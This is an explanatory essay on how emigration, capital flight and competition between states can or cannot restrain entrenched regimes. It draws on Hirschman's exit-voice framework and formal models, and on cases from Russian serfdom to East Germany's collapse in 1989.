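# Emigration, exit and competition between states as limits on entrenched regimes

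## What does it mean for exit to limit a ruler?

In the study of politics, exit means leaving a state, or moving one's money, firm or activity out of its reach. Rulers depend, some much more than others, on people who work, pay taxes, invest and serve in armies, and the chance that those people will leave can deter a ruler from mistreating them. Writers on government have pointed to this restraint since at least the eighteenth century. Economists study a version of it as competition between jurisdictions, in which governments compete for mobile people, capital and firms. Rulers know about it too, and some have built fences to stop people from leaving.

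North Korea is a current case. Its northern border, nearly all of it with China, is more than 1,300 kilometres long. Human Rights Watch (2022) found from satellite images that since early 2020 the authorities had built new fences there and added second layers in places. It later measured almost 500 kilometres of new fence along six stretches totalling 321 kilometres. The government gave Covid-19 as its reason, but Human Rights Watch concluded, as the German broadcaster DW reported, that the main purpose was to stop North Koreans from fleeing hunger and repression. Later events favour that reading. By early 2024 the border had reopened, largely for trade with China according to BBC's *Images show North Korea sealing its border with China*, yet Human Rights Watch (2024) still described it as effectively sealed.

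Exit limits a ruler only if he treats people better, or holds power less securely, than he would if nobody could leave. A government that spends heavily on keeping people in must expect to lose something when they go, but that prospect does not necessarily restrain it. Kim Jong Un's government fears departures, and it responded by making them nearly impossible while repression at home grew harsher.

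### Exit, voice and loyalty

The vocabulary comes from Albert O. Hirschman, an economist who had himself left Berlin in 1933. In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* he asked what makes firms, organisations and states recover once they have begun to get worse. Their customers or members can exit: they stop buying, resign or emigrate. Or they can use voice, which in the case of a state means trying to change it from within by complaint, protest, voting or organising. Nothing forces a person to choose between the two, as Hirschman (2008), in *Exit and voice*, pointed out; one can protest and then leave, or protest on the way out. One can also do neither and keep quiet, and under a harsh government most people do. Loyalty, in the book, is an attachment that delays exit. Loyal members stay longer than a cool comparison of the alternatives would advise, and some of them spend the time complaining.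 (The formal game that political scientists later built on the book has a thinner use for the word: there, loyalty just means staying without protest.)

Economists in 1970 mostly trusted exit to correct failing firms. If a firm makes worse shoes, it loses buyers, and the managers see revenue fall and make better shoes. Hirschman thought this works only if some customers are alert enough to leave early, which warns the managers, while others are slow enough to stay, which gives the firm time to fix the problem before it goes bankrupt.

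Hirschman's counter-example to the idea that competition forces improvement was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad even though lorries competed with it. They competed even for groundnuts, a bulky cargo that had to travel some 800 miles from the north of the country to the ports. Hirschman argued that the shippers who minded most about delays and losses, and who would otherwise have made trouble for the management, switched to lorries. He also argued that the lost revenue did the managers little harm, because they could count on the national treasury to cover the deficit. He thought the managers of a monopoly railway would have found angry customers harder to ignore, because those customers would have had no other way to get their groundnuts to the sea.

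A ruler whose income does not depend on his subjects is in much the same position as those managers. If his sharpest critics emigrate, he faces less criticism and loses no income.

Hirschman later decided that his book had been biased against voice. It had treated exit as generally requiring no sacrifice unless loyalty got in the way, and voice as taking time, effort and money. The protests that followed the American invasion of Cambodia and the shootings at Kent State University in 1970 reminded him that people do not always experience protest as a burden. For states, the assumption about exit needs the larger correction. Changing one's brand of shoes is easy, but an emigrant gives up a job, a circle of friends and often a language, and in some countries risks prison or being shot at the border.

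### From customers to citizens

The 1970 book contains little about states. Hirschman addressed them directly in *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978), beginning with societies that have none. He cited the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's account of the Nambikuara of central Brazil. Families who found a chief too demanding, or who went hungry under him, left and joined a band with a better one, so no chief could gather much power. Hirschman concluded that a state cannot survive if its citizens can leave with almost no difficulty and routinely do so when dissatisfied. Every state therefore depends on some obstacle to leaving, even if it is only people's ordinary reluctance to move.

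He added a caution from other scholars, who had argued that where lords needed labourers, empty land encouraged slavery. Because the land made it easy for workers to leave, lords had reason to tie them down. Being needed gives people a hold over a ruler, but it also gives him a motive to lock them in.

Eighteenth-century writers were more hopeful. Montesquieu admired the bill of exchange, a written order to pay that let merchants move their wealth abroad without leaving a trace. He thought that princes who could no longer seize such wealth had to govern more wisely than they had intended. Turgot, the French statesman and economist, expected emigration to have the same effect. In 1778 he wrote that America now offered an asylum to the oppressed of all nations, and that this would "oblige the European Governments to be just and enlightened". Hirschman remarked that Turgot was treating a state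 that loses citizens like a firm that loses customers.

Nineteenth-century emigration did not straightforwardly confirm Turgot's view. Europeans left for America in enormous numbers, and their governments, which had long prohibited emigration, mostly allowed it because it served their interests. Hirschman's basic claim about states is therefore modest. Exit may push a government to improve, but it may also relieve the government of its critics or, in a small country next to a large and attractive one, threaten its existence.

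### What leaves, and how its leaving acts on a ruler

When someone emigrates, the state loses a worker, a taxpayer and perhaps a soldier, but emigration is the slowest and most painful kind of exit for the person leaving. People can move money abroad faster, and without leaving home. When a firm moves its headquarters, a factory or a laboratory abroad, jobs and know-how go too, though most of the employees may remain. In virtual exit, a person stays in the country but escapes part of the state's control over information, communication or money, for instance by listening to foreign broadcasts or saving in a foreign currency.

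Hirschman stressed that differences in income and wealth make the ability to vote with one's feet very unequal, and he was less enthusiastic about mobile capital than Montesquieu had been. Owners move their money when a despot threatens to seize it, but also when an elected government proposes to tax the rich or pay for social reform. Exit therefore restrains rulers from doing whatever people with the means to leave dislike, not only from ruling arbitrarily.

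Exit can limit a ruler through the losses it causes, such as less revenue, fewer doctors and a smaller army. The threat of exit can also limit a ruler, even if nobody leaves. In Montesquieu's account, princes refrained from seizing wealth because they could foresee that its owners would move it abroad. This makes the effect of exit hard to measure. A country with little emigration may have a contented population, a ruler who has already made concessions, or borders that people can't easily cross.

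Departure can also act as a signal. When many colleagues and neighbours leave, those who remain learn how many others are unhappy, and some take courage from it. East Germany in 1989 is the standard example. Hirschman (1993) argues in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* that mass flight to West Germany and growing demonstrations together brought down the communist government, although people had until then experienced flight and protest mainly as alternatives. This corrected his earlier emphasis. The Nigerian shippers had left quietly and taken their complaints with them, whereas the East Germans who fled helped bring others into the streets.

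### Why exit matters most under entrenched regimes

An entrenched regime is a government whose rulers have made their removal very unlikely for a long time. It may hold no elections, or only ones the opposition cannot win, and it imprisons people who organise. Voice in such a country is dangerous, and its success depends on how many people join in, which nobody can know in advance. Half a million protesters may bring the government down, but ten will go to prison. Leaving requires no such coordination, because a family can decide to go without telling anyone. Where voting and protest have failed, exit may be the only response to bad government that ordinary people can still make on their own.

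Exit is possible because people can decide privately to leave, but that privacy also weakens it as a limit on the ruler. A hundred thousand people leaving separately make no collective demand, and the ruler has nobody to negotiate with. Those most ready to leave may also be the people who would have led the protests. And a regime with the police and informers to suppress voice already has much of what it needs to control a border.

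### A four-part test

Exit can be expected to win concessions from such a ruler only when all of these hold:

1. People can get out.
2. Another place will take them.
3. The ruler loses something he values when they go.
4. Conceding costs him less than closing the door.

A ruler whose people want to leave can let them go, concede enough to keep them, or shut them in. These options would cause him losses of *L*, *C* and *D* respectively, and he will concede only if *C* is smaller than both *L* and *D*. Only losses to the ruler himself count. According to Human Rights Watch (2025), the UN human rights office found in a 2025 review of North Korea's record that restrictions on markets and movement had worsened hunger. That hunger is terrible, but it adds to *D* only so far as it hurts or endangers the people who rule.

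Exit fails to limit the regime in North Korea because people cannot easily leave. Human Rights Watch found that the country's border measures greatly reduced attempts to seek asylum abroad. Fences are a crude example of exit controls, the means by which a state stops or selects people who want to leave. An exit visa is a permit that citizens need from their own state before they may go. An exit ban stops one named person, which lets a government keep a particular engineer or critic while everyone else travels freely.

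People who are free to leave still need another country to admit them. Hirschman thought that restrictions on entry partly explained why so few states after the Second World War had suffered mass departures like those that alarmed Ireland and East Germany in the 1950s. Even where entry is legal, emigration depends heavily on conditions in the destination country. The Irish could move to Britain, where they found a familiar language and similar surroundings, and between 1956 and 1961 about 15 in every thousand left Ireland each year. The outflow dropped considerably in the 1960s. Hirschman left open whether the cause was better Irish policy or a troubled British economy with less room for newcomers. To the extent that it was the British economy, the pressure on the Irish government eased for reasons unrelated to how it governed.

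Nineteenth-century Europeans could leave and America accepted them, but their rulers lost little that they wanted to keep. Emigration slowed the growth of crowded populations and never left industry visibly short of labour. It also worked as a safety valve, lowering the pressure on regimes by removing discontented people, including many socialists, anarchists and would-be revolutionaries. Some authoritarian governments have gone further and deported their opponents. But Hirschman also suggested that, with so many of the disaffected gone, European governments may have found it safer to extend the vote to those who stayed. If so, exit contributed to reform by making rulers feel secure, which is nearly the reverse of what Turgot had in mind.

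Ireland and East Germany both worried about emigration, but Ireland made concessions while East Germany stopped people from leaving. By the late 1950s the Irish had stopped describing emigration as a safety valve and begun to speak of a country bleeding to death. The parties drew up plans, emigration became an issue in a parliamentary election for the first time, and in 1958 a national economic plan met no opposition. The plan attracted foreign capital and spurred industry. East Germany's government had rather similar worries and built the Berlin Wall in 1961.

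Concessions need not be economic. Hirschman listed other things that make people more reluctant to leave, among them national prestige, a fairly equal distribution of income, a record of staying out of wars, and civil liberties. He also included the pleasure of understanding one's own country's peculiar ways, which nobody can take abroad. An entrenched ruler can supply some of these, such as prestige, without much risk. But civil liberties would give his opponents the means to remove him, so for him *C* may exceed any loss from emigration.

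This also limits how much one can conclude from the Irish case. Ireland was a democracy, and politicians who ignored emigration or tried to stop it by force would have had to answer to voters, so exit succeeded there with the help of voice. A ruler who faces no election has less reason to give way, and whether he does depends a good deal on how much he needs the particular people who are threatening to leave.

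## When does a threat to leave win concessions?

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder 2017) treats this question as a game between a citizen and a government. It begins just after the government has taken something from the citizen, perhaps by raising her taxes or removing one of her rights. In the game, what it took is worth 1. The citizen can leave, protest, or stay quietly ("loyalty"). If she protests, the government either gives back what it took or ignores her. If it ignores her, she then chooses between leaving and staying.

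Three numbers decide what happens:

- *E* is what leaving is worth to her, compared with staying quietly, which counts as 0. It takes in everything from wages abroad to the danger at the border, so it can be negative.
- *c* is what protest costs her. It is always above 0, and under a harsh government it may include prison.
- *L* is what her staying is worth to the government, in taxes, work or political support.

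The government therefore loses *L* if she leaves, as in the comparison of *L*, *C* and *D* above. It loses *C* if it concedes, and *C* is fixed at 1. There is no *D* because the government in this game cannot close the border.

| How the game ends | Citizen gets | Government gets |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | *E* | 1 |
| She stays quietly | 0 | 1 + *L* |
| She protests and the government gives way | 1 − *c* | *L* |
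| She protests, the government ignores her, she leaves | *E* − *c* | 1 |
| She protests, the government ignores her, she stays | −*c* | 1 + *L* |

Solving the game starts with the last decision, which she makes if the government has ignored her protest. She has already lost *c* by protesting, whatever she does next, so she leaves if *E* is above 0 and otherwise stays.

The government can foresee this. If *E* is 0 or less, it knows she will stay. Ignoring her then brings it 1 + *L* and conceding brings only *L*, so it ignores her however valuable she is. If *E* is above 0, ignoring her brings it 1 and conceding brings it *L*, so it concedes only if *L* is above 1. Clark and colleagues call such a government dependent on this citizen because it values her continued support more than what it would give up to keep it. A government for which *L* is 1 or less is autonomous of her.

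At her first move, if she expects the government to give way, protest is worth 1 − *c* to her, and she prefers it to leaving as long as *E* is no greater than that. So protest succeeds only if she has a credible threat to leave (*E* above 0), the government depends on her (*L* above 1) and protest is worth its cost (*E* no more than 1 − *c*).

### The same citizen under two governments

When *E* = 0.3, *c* = 0.2 and *L* = 1.5, a citizen would leave if the government ignored her protest, because leaving would give her 0.1 and staying −0.2. The government would get 1 if she left and 1.5 if it conceded, so it concedes. Protesting therefore gives her 0.8, compared with 0.3 for leaving at once and 0 for staying silent, so she protests and wins the concession.

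If *L* falls to 0.5 and nothing else changes, the government gets 0.5 from conceding and 1 from letting her go. It would ignore a protest, so she leaves without bothering to protest and gets 0.3. The government would still have preferred her to stay and keep silent, which would have been worth 1.5 to it, but it won't return something worth 1 to keep her when her staying adds only 0.5.

If *L* is again 1.5 but protest is more dangerous, with *c* = 0.8, a successful protest would bring her only 0.2. She therefore leaves, although the government would have given way if she had protested. Clark and colleagues think this helps explain why rich people under repressive regimes often go abroad without protesting first. If leaving is instead worth −0.1 to her, she stays and does not protest, and the government keeps both her loyalty and what it took, even if *L* rises to 10.

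In all these cases, the government has already taken something from the citizen. Clark and colleagues also let it decide beforehand whether to take anything. An autonomous government still does. A dependent government takes nothing from a citizen who can credibly leave, even where protest is too dangerous to be worth trying, because it can foresee that she would go. Protest therefore doesn't have to be a realistic option for her when the ruler thinks ahead, as Montesquieu's princes did.

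Dependence has to be judged separately for each government and each group of people. Clark and colleagues cite Mexico between 1876 and 1929. Its governments took care of industries that used sophisticated technology, whose skilled people could go elsewhere, but preyed on the general population.

They also warn against treating a population's silence as evidence that the government doesn't need its people. When *E* is negative, dependent and autonomous governments behave alike, so North Koreans' silence doesn't show how much the regime depends on them.

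In practice the citizen may not know *L* either. Suppose she has the original *E* and *c* but must guess what sort of government she faces. She gets 0.1 if she protests and fails, 0.8 if she protests and succeeds, and 0.3 if she leaves at once. Protest is then worth trying if she thinks the chance of a dependent government is above about 29 per cent. Protests fail in the model because of this uncertainty, since with full information nobody would start one that was bound to fail. Citizens can also benefit when the government can't tell who is able to leave, because people with nowhere to go can protest as though they had somewhere, and the government may give way to them too.

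### Can having no way out make people stronger?

Clark and colleagues conclude that voice is entirely ineffective without a credible exit threat. *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (Gehlbach 2006) reports a different view from the political scientist Leonard Schoppa, who drew on policy changes in Japan. He argued that organisations respond to pressure when exit is large, or when it is so small that people use voice instead. When exit is between these levels, organisations can ignore the pressure.

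People who cannot escape a harm individually have more cause to organise against it. If a ruler makes drinking water five times more expensive, for example, nobody can go without it. When moving is hard, people also live beside the same neighbours for years and tend to learn whom they can rely on. A ruler may not know how far he can push a province until people protest, and he may back off at the first signs of organisation, long before anyone is able to overthrow him. Moderately easy exit would remove some of the organisers without frightening the ruler.

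Clark and colleagues' conclusion depends partly on the assumption that a protest does the government the same harm whether it concedes or not, so the harm cannot affect its choice. This assumption fits a petition or a one-day march, but not a general strike, which keeps hurting the government until it gives way. Suppose that ignoring a protest lowers the government's payoff by a further amount *k*. A citizen with no exit at all can then win concessions, provided *k* is above 1. For example, with *E* = −0.1, *L* = 1.5 and *k* = 1.2, the government gets 1.5 if it concedes and 1.3 if it ignores her.

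Clark and colleagues could reply that strikers are exiting by withdrawing their work. They count as exit anything by which a citizen denies the government her loyalty, including voting against it, moving her savings or working less. This broad definition makes it much easier to defend the claim that voice depends on exit, but the claim is then hardly about emigration. If exit means only leaving the country, voice can work without it.

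Gehlbach's model gives some support to both sides. A ruler and his citizens divide a policy worth 1 in total. If the citizens leave, they get *q*<sub>C</sub> and he gets *q*<sub>L</sub>, which add up to less than 1, so leaving wastes value they could have shared. The ruler makes unorganised citizens a take-it-or-leave-it offer of *q*<sub>C</sub>, just enough to keep them from leaving. Organised citizens get that plus half the value that leaving would waste, but they give up *w* to organise.

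Suppose *q*<sub>L</sub> is 0.4 and the cost of organising, *w*, is 0.15. If leaving is worth 0.2 to the citizens, departure would waste 0.4. They organise and win a policy worth 0.4 to them, which leaves them 0.25 after the cost. If leaving is instead worth 0.35, departure would waste only 0.25. Half of that, 0.125, is less than the cost of organising, so they don't organise, and the ruler gives them 0.35. He concedes less than before, much as one would expect from Schoppa's argument, but the citizens are better off, with 0.35 rather than 0.25, because they avoid the cost of organising.

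This result assumes that everyone has the same chance of leaving, which Gehlbach acknowledges is a simplification. If only engineers can leave, the ruler may make an offer to them alone, and everyone else gains nothing and loses capable allies, which was Hirschman's complaint about the Nigerian railway.

Bednar (2006), in *Valuing Exit Options*, found a comparable effect in federations, where member governments enforce the rules on one another by threatening retaliation. Retaliation also hurts the member that carries it out. A member with somewhere else to go may leave the union rather than accept that harm, so the union can use only milder punishments, and its members cheat more. A member whose exit option is worse than belonging to a well-run union is therefore worse off than if it had no exit option. A protest movement also depends on people who could leave choosing to stay and share a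 burden.

The objection therefore holds for people who can organise. Under an entrenched regime, it is hard to make *k* large enough. The regime uses police and informers to keep it small, and closing the border does not weaken them. North Korea's closed border, for example, has not produced a mass movement.

### Governments that compete for residents

So far we have treated *E* as fixed, but it depends on what other governments offer, and a government that wants more residents can raise it by offering more. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, gave the classic account of many governments competing in this way, though he had American suburbs in mind rather than states. People have reason to understate how much they want parks or policing, in the hope that others will pay. Tiebout argued that they reveal what they want by moving. For example, a family that cares about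 schools moves to a town with good ones and pays that town's taxes.

For this to work, Tiebout assumed that people are free to move and do so whenever another town suits them better, and that they know what every town offers and have many to choose from. He imagined everyone living on dividends, so that no job tied them to a place. One town's services must not help or harm its neighbours. He also assumed that each town has a best size, at which its services cost least per resident, because something such as beach space is fixed. In his model, towns below this size look for newcomers and towns above it try to lose people. He admitted that real people are neither perfectly mobile nor perfectly informed, and that the more it costs to move, the worse the outcome.

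Nearly all of this is doubtful between states. An emigrant usually needs a job in the new country, and very few countries may be willing to admit her. Even in Tiebout's model, towns that have reached their best size use zoning rules and informal agreements among estate agents to keep people out, and a family that can't get in has to take its next choice.

The towns in Tiebout's model do not respond to discontent. Their budgets are fixed, and people choose among them. Tiebout addressed bad management in a footnote, writing that an official whose costs are high compared with those of similar towns "will find himself out of a job". Competition lets voters make that comparison, but they must also be able to remove him. An entrenched ruler can stay in power for decades even when his country compares badly with others.

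Later economists have disagreed about how well the system works even for suburbs. Wooders (1999), in *Multijurisdictional economies, the Tiebout Hypothesis, and sorting*, argued with support from game theory that competition for residents comes close to the best outcome where it makes sense to have several jurisdictions. Calabrese, Epple and Romano found that under property taxes a single central government is frequently more efficient, because poorer households move into richer communities, occupy little housing there and so avoid much of the tax.

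That dispute is about efficiency. In 1981, Dennis Epple and Allan Zelenitz asked whether competition also stops officials from enriching themselves. They found that it does so only partly, even when residents move freely among many jurisdictions, because land cannot move. Suppose a household will pay 1,000 a month in rent and tax together to live in any of several similar towns. One town charges 100 in tax and spends it on services, so a house there rents for 900. The council then raises the tax to 250, and its members keep the extra 150 for themselves. Tenants would leave if rents stayed at 900, so rents fall to 750, and people are still willing to live there.

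The threat to leave has protected the tenants from any loss, but the landowners have lost 150 a month on each house. Selling doesn't help them, because buyers will offer less to account for the tax. Owners who earn too little will let houses decay or stop building them, which limits how much the council can take, but more competitors would not reduce that amount to zero. The landowners need votes or courts to stop the council altogether. Farmland, mines and oilfields can't leave a state either, so a ruler who lives on them can let his subjects move freely and still take a great deal.

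### Scarce workers and serfdom

Lords have sometimes tied workers down where labour is scarce and land is plentiful, as Hirschman cautioned. In the models, workers should do well under these conditions, since *L* is high and *E* ought to be high too. Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, explained why lords restrict them instead. Where good land is free, a labourer can earn on his own farm nearly everything he could produce for an employer. An employer has to match that to keep him, which leaves the employer almost nothing to live on. Domar concluded that any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can exist together, but never all three. The northern American colonies had free land and free farmers, so most farms there were family farms. In Russia the state wanted a class of landowners, so the peasants lost their freedom.

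Moscow fought Poland-Lithuania and Sweden for 50 of the 103 years up to 1595, and fought the Crimean Tatars almost continuously. Taxes could not pay for armies on this scale, so the government gave its soldiers estates for peasants to work. But the peasants were moving away to the better soil of the Volga, which Russia began to conquer in 1552. Landowners competed fiercely for those who remained. The great magnates did best, by offering privileges and protection, and they favoured the peasants' freedom to move. For a time, exit worked much as Turgot later hoped it would.

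The lesser landowners, who were losing this competition, wanted the government to end it. Tax collectors disliked migration because it upset their accounts. Even the remaining villagers objected, because they had to pay the leavers' share of the taxes until the next census. Ivan the Terrible and the turmoil of 1598–1613 then broke the power of the magnates, which had been the peasants' best protection. The peasants had been free in 1550 but were serfs a century later. The landowners and the state had made *E* negative because *L* was so high.

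Domar argued that free land leads to serfdom only if a government is willing to bind the peasants, but he could not explain when governments would be. Western Europe after the Black Death was his most awkward case. The plague of 1348–49 made labour scarce across the continent, which gave English lords strong reason to restore the serfdom that had been declining before it, but they failed. Domar suggested that the lords were divided, because those who had lost many peasants wanted to attract peasants from other estates and only those who had lost few wanted everyone held in place. He also considered whether lords had turned to sheep, which need few workers, but dropped the idea because exports of English wool fell from 12 million pounds in 1350 to 8.7 million in 1400.

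In much of eastern Europe serfdom grew harsher instead. Historians have mostly taken this contrast as a refutation of Domar. According to Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards (2021), in *Was Domar Right?*, Michael Postan argued that scarcity weakened English serfdom by letting serfs leave for better opportunities on empty farms and in urban workshops. Robert Brenner held that the struggle between lords and peasants, not scarcity, decided both outcomes. Klein and colleagues point out that comparing countries is a poor test, because countries with different institutions can respond differently to the same shock. They compared villages within Bohemia in 1757 and found that landlords extracted more forced labour where land was plentiful relative to people. The effect was moderate for human labour alone and much larger when they included the draught animals that serfs had to bring.

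This supports part of Domar's idea. But Bohemian lords already controlled movement in 1757, so the evidence from the villages shows how hard lords pressed people who could not leave, but not why lords could stop them leaving in the first place. The earlier history helps explain that. The law spared lords from having to compete for labour, because a serf needed his lord's consent even to move to another village on the same estate, and the state obliged lords to return one another's runaways. Villages also reported illegal departures, because the remaining serfs would have to make up the work.

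Conning's *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom and the Roads to Agrarian Capitalism* adds the initial distribution of land to Domar's account. This distribution also affects exit, because peasants can't move to empty land where a few owners hold all of it.

### Did Europe's divisions restrain its rulers?

A government could make Bohemian lords return runaways, but no higher authority could make Europe's rulers do the same. After Rome fell, no empire ever reunited western Europe, whereas successive dynasties reunited China. A merchant or heretical scholar in trouble with one European prince could look to another for protection, and a prince who drove such people out might strengthen his rivals. Eric Jones's *The European Miracle* (1981) and Walter Scheidel's *Escape from Rome* (2019) both argue that this rivalry helps explain why Europe grew rich and why its rulers became less arbitrary.

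Seventeenth-century England offers some support. Clark and colleagues, following Robert Bates and Donald Lien, describe a crown that needed money for its wars from wool producers, merchants and financiers, whose wealth was hard to count and easy to hide. The crown had to listen to them to tax them. They had power because they could put their assets out of the crown's reach, mostly without emigrating.

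But rivalry between states also leads to war, and in Russia the cost of war led the government to bind the peasants. Moscow and Poland-Lithuania were as much a part of this rivalry as England was. If political division restrained rulers in the west, some other factor must explain why it did not do so in the east. The most likely factors are the ones left over from the argument about serfdom, namely whether landowners were united and whether the state would enforce their demands. India was also split among rival states for long periods without a similar result, so division alone cannot have been sufficient.

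Rulers who lost people did not always change their policies. When Louis XIV outlawed Protestant worship in France in 1685, he forbade ordinary Protestants to leave. Well over a hundred thousand left anyway, many of them skilled craftsmen, and Brandenburg, England and the Dutch Republic welcomed them. Europe's division into separate states greatly helped these refugees, but it did much less for the Protestants who stayed, because Louis cared more about religious uniformity than about the people he was losing. He never restored Protestants' right to worship.

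## What did emigration do to East Germany?

East Germany's rulers, unlike Louis XIV, badly wanted to keep the people who were leaving. The Soviet Union set up the state in 1949 in the part of Germany its army occupied, and a communist party, the SED, ran it for forty years. By August 1961 about 2.7 million people had left for West Germany, roughly 15 per cent of the 1949 population. The government then built the Berlin Wall to keep the rest in. When another way out opened in 1989, the government fell within months.

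### The way out through Berlin

About half of those who left before the Wall was built were under 25, and many had just finished training that the state had paid for. Their departure left an ageing country short of doctors, engineers and farmers. It also embarrassed a government that claimed to be building the better Germany.

In May 1952 the East German government fenced the border with West Germany and cleared a restricted zone behind it. The government wanted to stop people from leaving, and early reunification had become unlikely because West Germany was about to sign treaties tying it to the Western powers. But Berlin lay deep inside East Germany, and the four victors of the war still held it jointly. Anyone who reached the Soviet sector could take a local train to a Western one and fly out. Closing that route meant breaking the four-power arrangement and risking a confrontation with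 the United States, and for nine years the Soviet leaders would not allow it.

Emigration did help to win concessions once during those years. In June 1953 Stalin's successors, alarmed partly by the number of people leaving, ordered the SED to slow its drive towards socialism. The party eased the pressure on farmers and shopkeepers and offered to return property to refugees who came back. But it kept an increase in workers' production quotas, and within days strikes over the quotas had become a revolt. *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann 1997) puts the number who took part at 500,000. Soviet troops crushed the revolt. The SED had reason to conclude that concessions could endanger it at least as much as emigration did.

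Departures rose again when the government forced the remaining independent farmers into collectives in 1960. About 30,000 people left in July 1961 alone. Moscow finally consented, and on 13 August police and troops closed the boundary around West Berlin, at first with barbed wire.

West Germany regarded East Germans as its own citizens. According to the *Supplementary Materials* of Carlo Horz and Moritz Marbach's study of East German prisoners, arrivals could get a passport and identity card at any registry office. Those who also wanted financial help applied for refugee status. Officials refused 62.9 per cent of these applications in 1950, 3.8 per cent in 1957 and about 1 per cent after that. East Germans who crossed into West Berlin therefore had the right to live and work in a richer country whose language they already spoke. South Korea makes North Koreans much the same offer, but very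 few can get there.

Until August 1961, people could leave East Germany, another state would take them, and the regime lost people it needed. It still did not offer enough to keep them, which would probably have meant private farms, a free press and elections that the SED would have lost. Once Moscow agreed to close the border, *D* was lower than either *C* or *L*.

### What did the Wall gain the regime?

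After the Berlin Wall was built, emigration fell from around 200,000 a year to a few tens of thousands, many of them pensioners, whom the state was content to lose. The government could now expect the nurses it trained to stay. The SED ruled for another 28 years, and it probably would not have lasted that long if the border in Berlin had stayed open.

At least 140 people died at the Berlin Wall, most of them while trying to escape, and others died on the border with West Germany. The state also paid for the fortifications and tens of thousands of border troops. The Wall was a bearable diplomatic embarrassment. The country had seemed in danger of emptying in 1961, but after West Germany signed a treaty normalising relations in 1972, most of the world recognised the East German state.

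The Wall did not produce more protest for 28 years, although Schoppa's argument that people with no way out turn to voice implies that it should have. Lohmann writes that mass demonstrations were unheard of between 1953 and 1989. East Germans knew what Soviet tanks had done, and the Stasi, the secret police, employed 86,000 people full-time. Bleiker's *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany* (1993) reports an early estimate that a tenth of the population worked for the Stasi in some way, but adds that the files suggest surveillance was less complete than people had feared. As in North Korea, closing the border did not weaken the police.

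### Prison for trying to leave

In *Economic Opportunities, Emigration and Exit Prisoners*, Horz and Marbach (2020) studied whether better jobs in the West led to more arrests in East Germany for trying to cross the border illegally.

In their model, a citizen decides whether to attempt an escape and the regime decides how hard to try to stop her, without either seeing the other's choice. For example, if a successful escape is worth 10 to her, prison −20 and staying at home 0, and the chance of arrest is one in five, an attempt is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. She tries if the trouble and expense of trying come to less than 4. If that burden is spread evenly from 0 to 10 across the population, 40 per cent of people try, 8 per cent go to prison and 32 per cent get away.

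Suppose that Western wages rise, raising the value of escape to 15, and the regime responds by raising the chance of arrest to three in ten. An attempt is now worth 4.5. The share of people who try to leave rises slightly, to 45 per cent, but 13.5 per cent of all people go to prison and only 31.5 per cent escape. In the model, better opportunities abroad always lead to more arrests, but whether more people get out depends on how strongly the regime reacts.

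To test this, Horz and Marbach rebuilt the secret database in which East Germany had recorded its prisoners since 1979, including their occupations and offences. They sorted the prisoners into 38 occupational groups and matched each group with the number of West German vacancies for the same kind of work over 36 quarters. They could then compare electricians, say, in one quarter with electricians in another, while allowing for changes that affected every trade at once. An average group had eight or nine such arrests a quarter, and locksmiths and mechanics had about 80. When West Germany had unusually many vacancies in an occupation, arrests in that occupation were three to six a quarter higher, depending on the comparison. Most other versions of the analysis give similar results, but one that caps extreme values shows almost no effect.

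They also found more exit prisoners in counties that could receive West German television, about one and a half to two more a year than in similar counties that could not. This supports the idea that people acted on what they knew of Western life, but the evidence is weaker because the difference shrinks by more than half without the six largest towns. In most versions of the analysis, it is then too small to distinguish from chance.

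The regime in this model can choose only how closely to guard the border. It cannot make concessions, so the study cannot show why East Germany confined its citizens instead of reforming. It does show that a more attractive destination does not necessarily help the people who want to reach it. A higher *E* strengthened the citizen in the game that Clark and colleagues analysed, but the government in that game could not stop the citizen from leaving.

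The arrests may also have encouraged protest. Steinert and Dworschak (2022), in *Political Imprisonment and Protest Mobilization*, argue from East German data for 1984 to 1989 that political imprisonment had this effect. Prisoners met other dissidents in prison and came out with a grievance and the standing to lead.

### From the Hungarian border to the Berlin Wall

By then the government was allowing more people to leave legally. It had loosened its rules under outside pressure in late 1983. *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates* (Michel, Miller and Peters, 2023) shows from the applications that officials approved opponents and pensioners more readily than professionals. In the first half of 1989, 46,000 people left with permission. But the government could not control departures through an opening in another country's border.

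Hungary's reforming communists began to take down the fence along the Austrian frontier on 2 May 1989. East Germans often spent their holidays in Hungary, and an agreement between the two governments obliged Hungary to stop them from going on to the West. On 19 August, 661 East Germans crossed into Austria during a "Pan-European Picnic" at the border. On 11 September Hungary set the agreement aside and let them all through.

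Other East Germans climbed into West German embassies and refused to leave. At the end of September the two German governments agreed to send those in Prague and Warsaw to the West by special train. The trains from Prague ran through East Germany so that its government could claim to be expelling the refugees, and people along the line learned how they had got out. Within days the embassy in Prague was full again. On 3 October the East German government stopped free travel to Czechoslovakia, the last country its citizens could visit without a visa. The next night about 3,000 people tried to get onto refugee trains at Dresden station, and the police beat them back.

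Bleiker's chronology gives most of these figures for 1989:

| Date | Departures | Protests |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August | 661 cross from Hungary into Austria | |
| 11–14 September | 15,000 leave through Hungary | |
| 25 September | | 6,000 in Leipzig |
| 30 September | 6,300 leave the embassies in Prague and Warsaw | |
| 2 October | | 25,000 in Leipzig |
| 3–4 October | about 7,600 more leave the Prague embassy | 3,000 at Dresden station |
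| 9 October | | 70,000 in Leipzig |
| 16 October | | 120,000 in Leipzig |
| 23 October | | 300,000 in Leipzig |
| 4 November | | at least 500,000 in East Berlin |
| 6 November | | 300,000 to 500,000 in Leipzig |
| 8 November | about 10,000 a day | |

Nobody properly counted the crowds at the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig. Bleiker gives a figure of 500,000 for 6 November, which would have been nearly the city's whole population. Lohmann's peak figure of just over 300,000 is easier to believe.

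These demonstrations grew out of Monday prayers at the Nikolaikirche, a Protestant church in the centre of Leipzig. At the start of September, many of the people outside the church were would-be emigrants, who chanted "we want out". Others answered "we're staying here", and a West Berlin newspaper reported that the two groups marched separately. Activists whom Hirschman interviewed in Leipzig in 1992 remembered "we're staying here" as meaning that they would stay although they did not like it, or as a warning to the government that it would not get rid of them. Both slogans could also be literal. When police surrounded demonstrators in October, "we want out" sometimes meant only that they wanted to get out of the police cordon.

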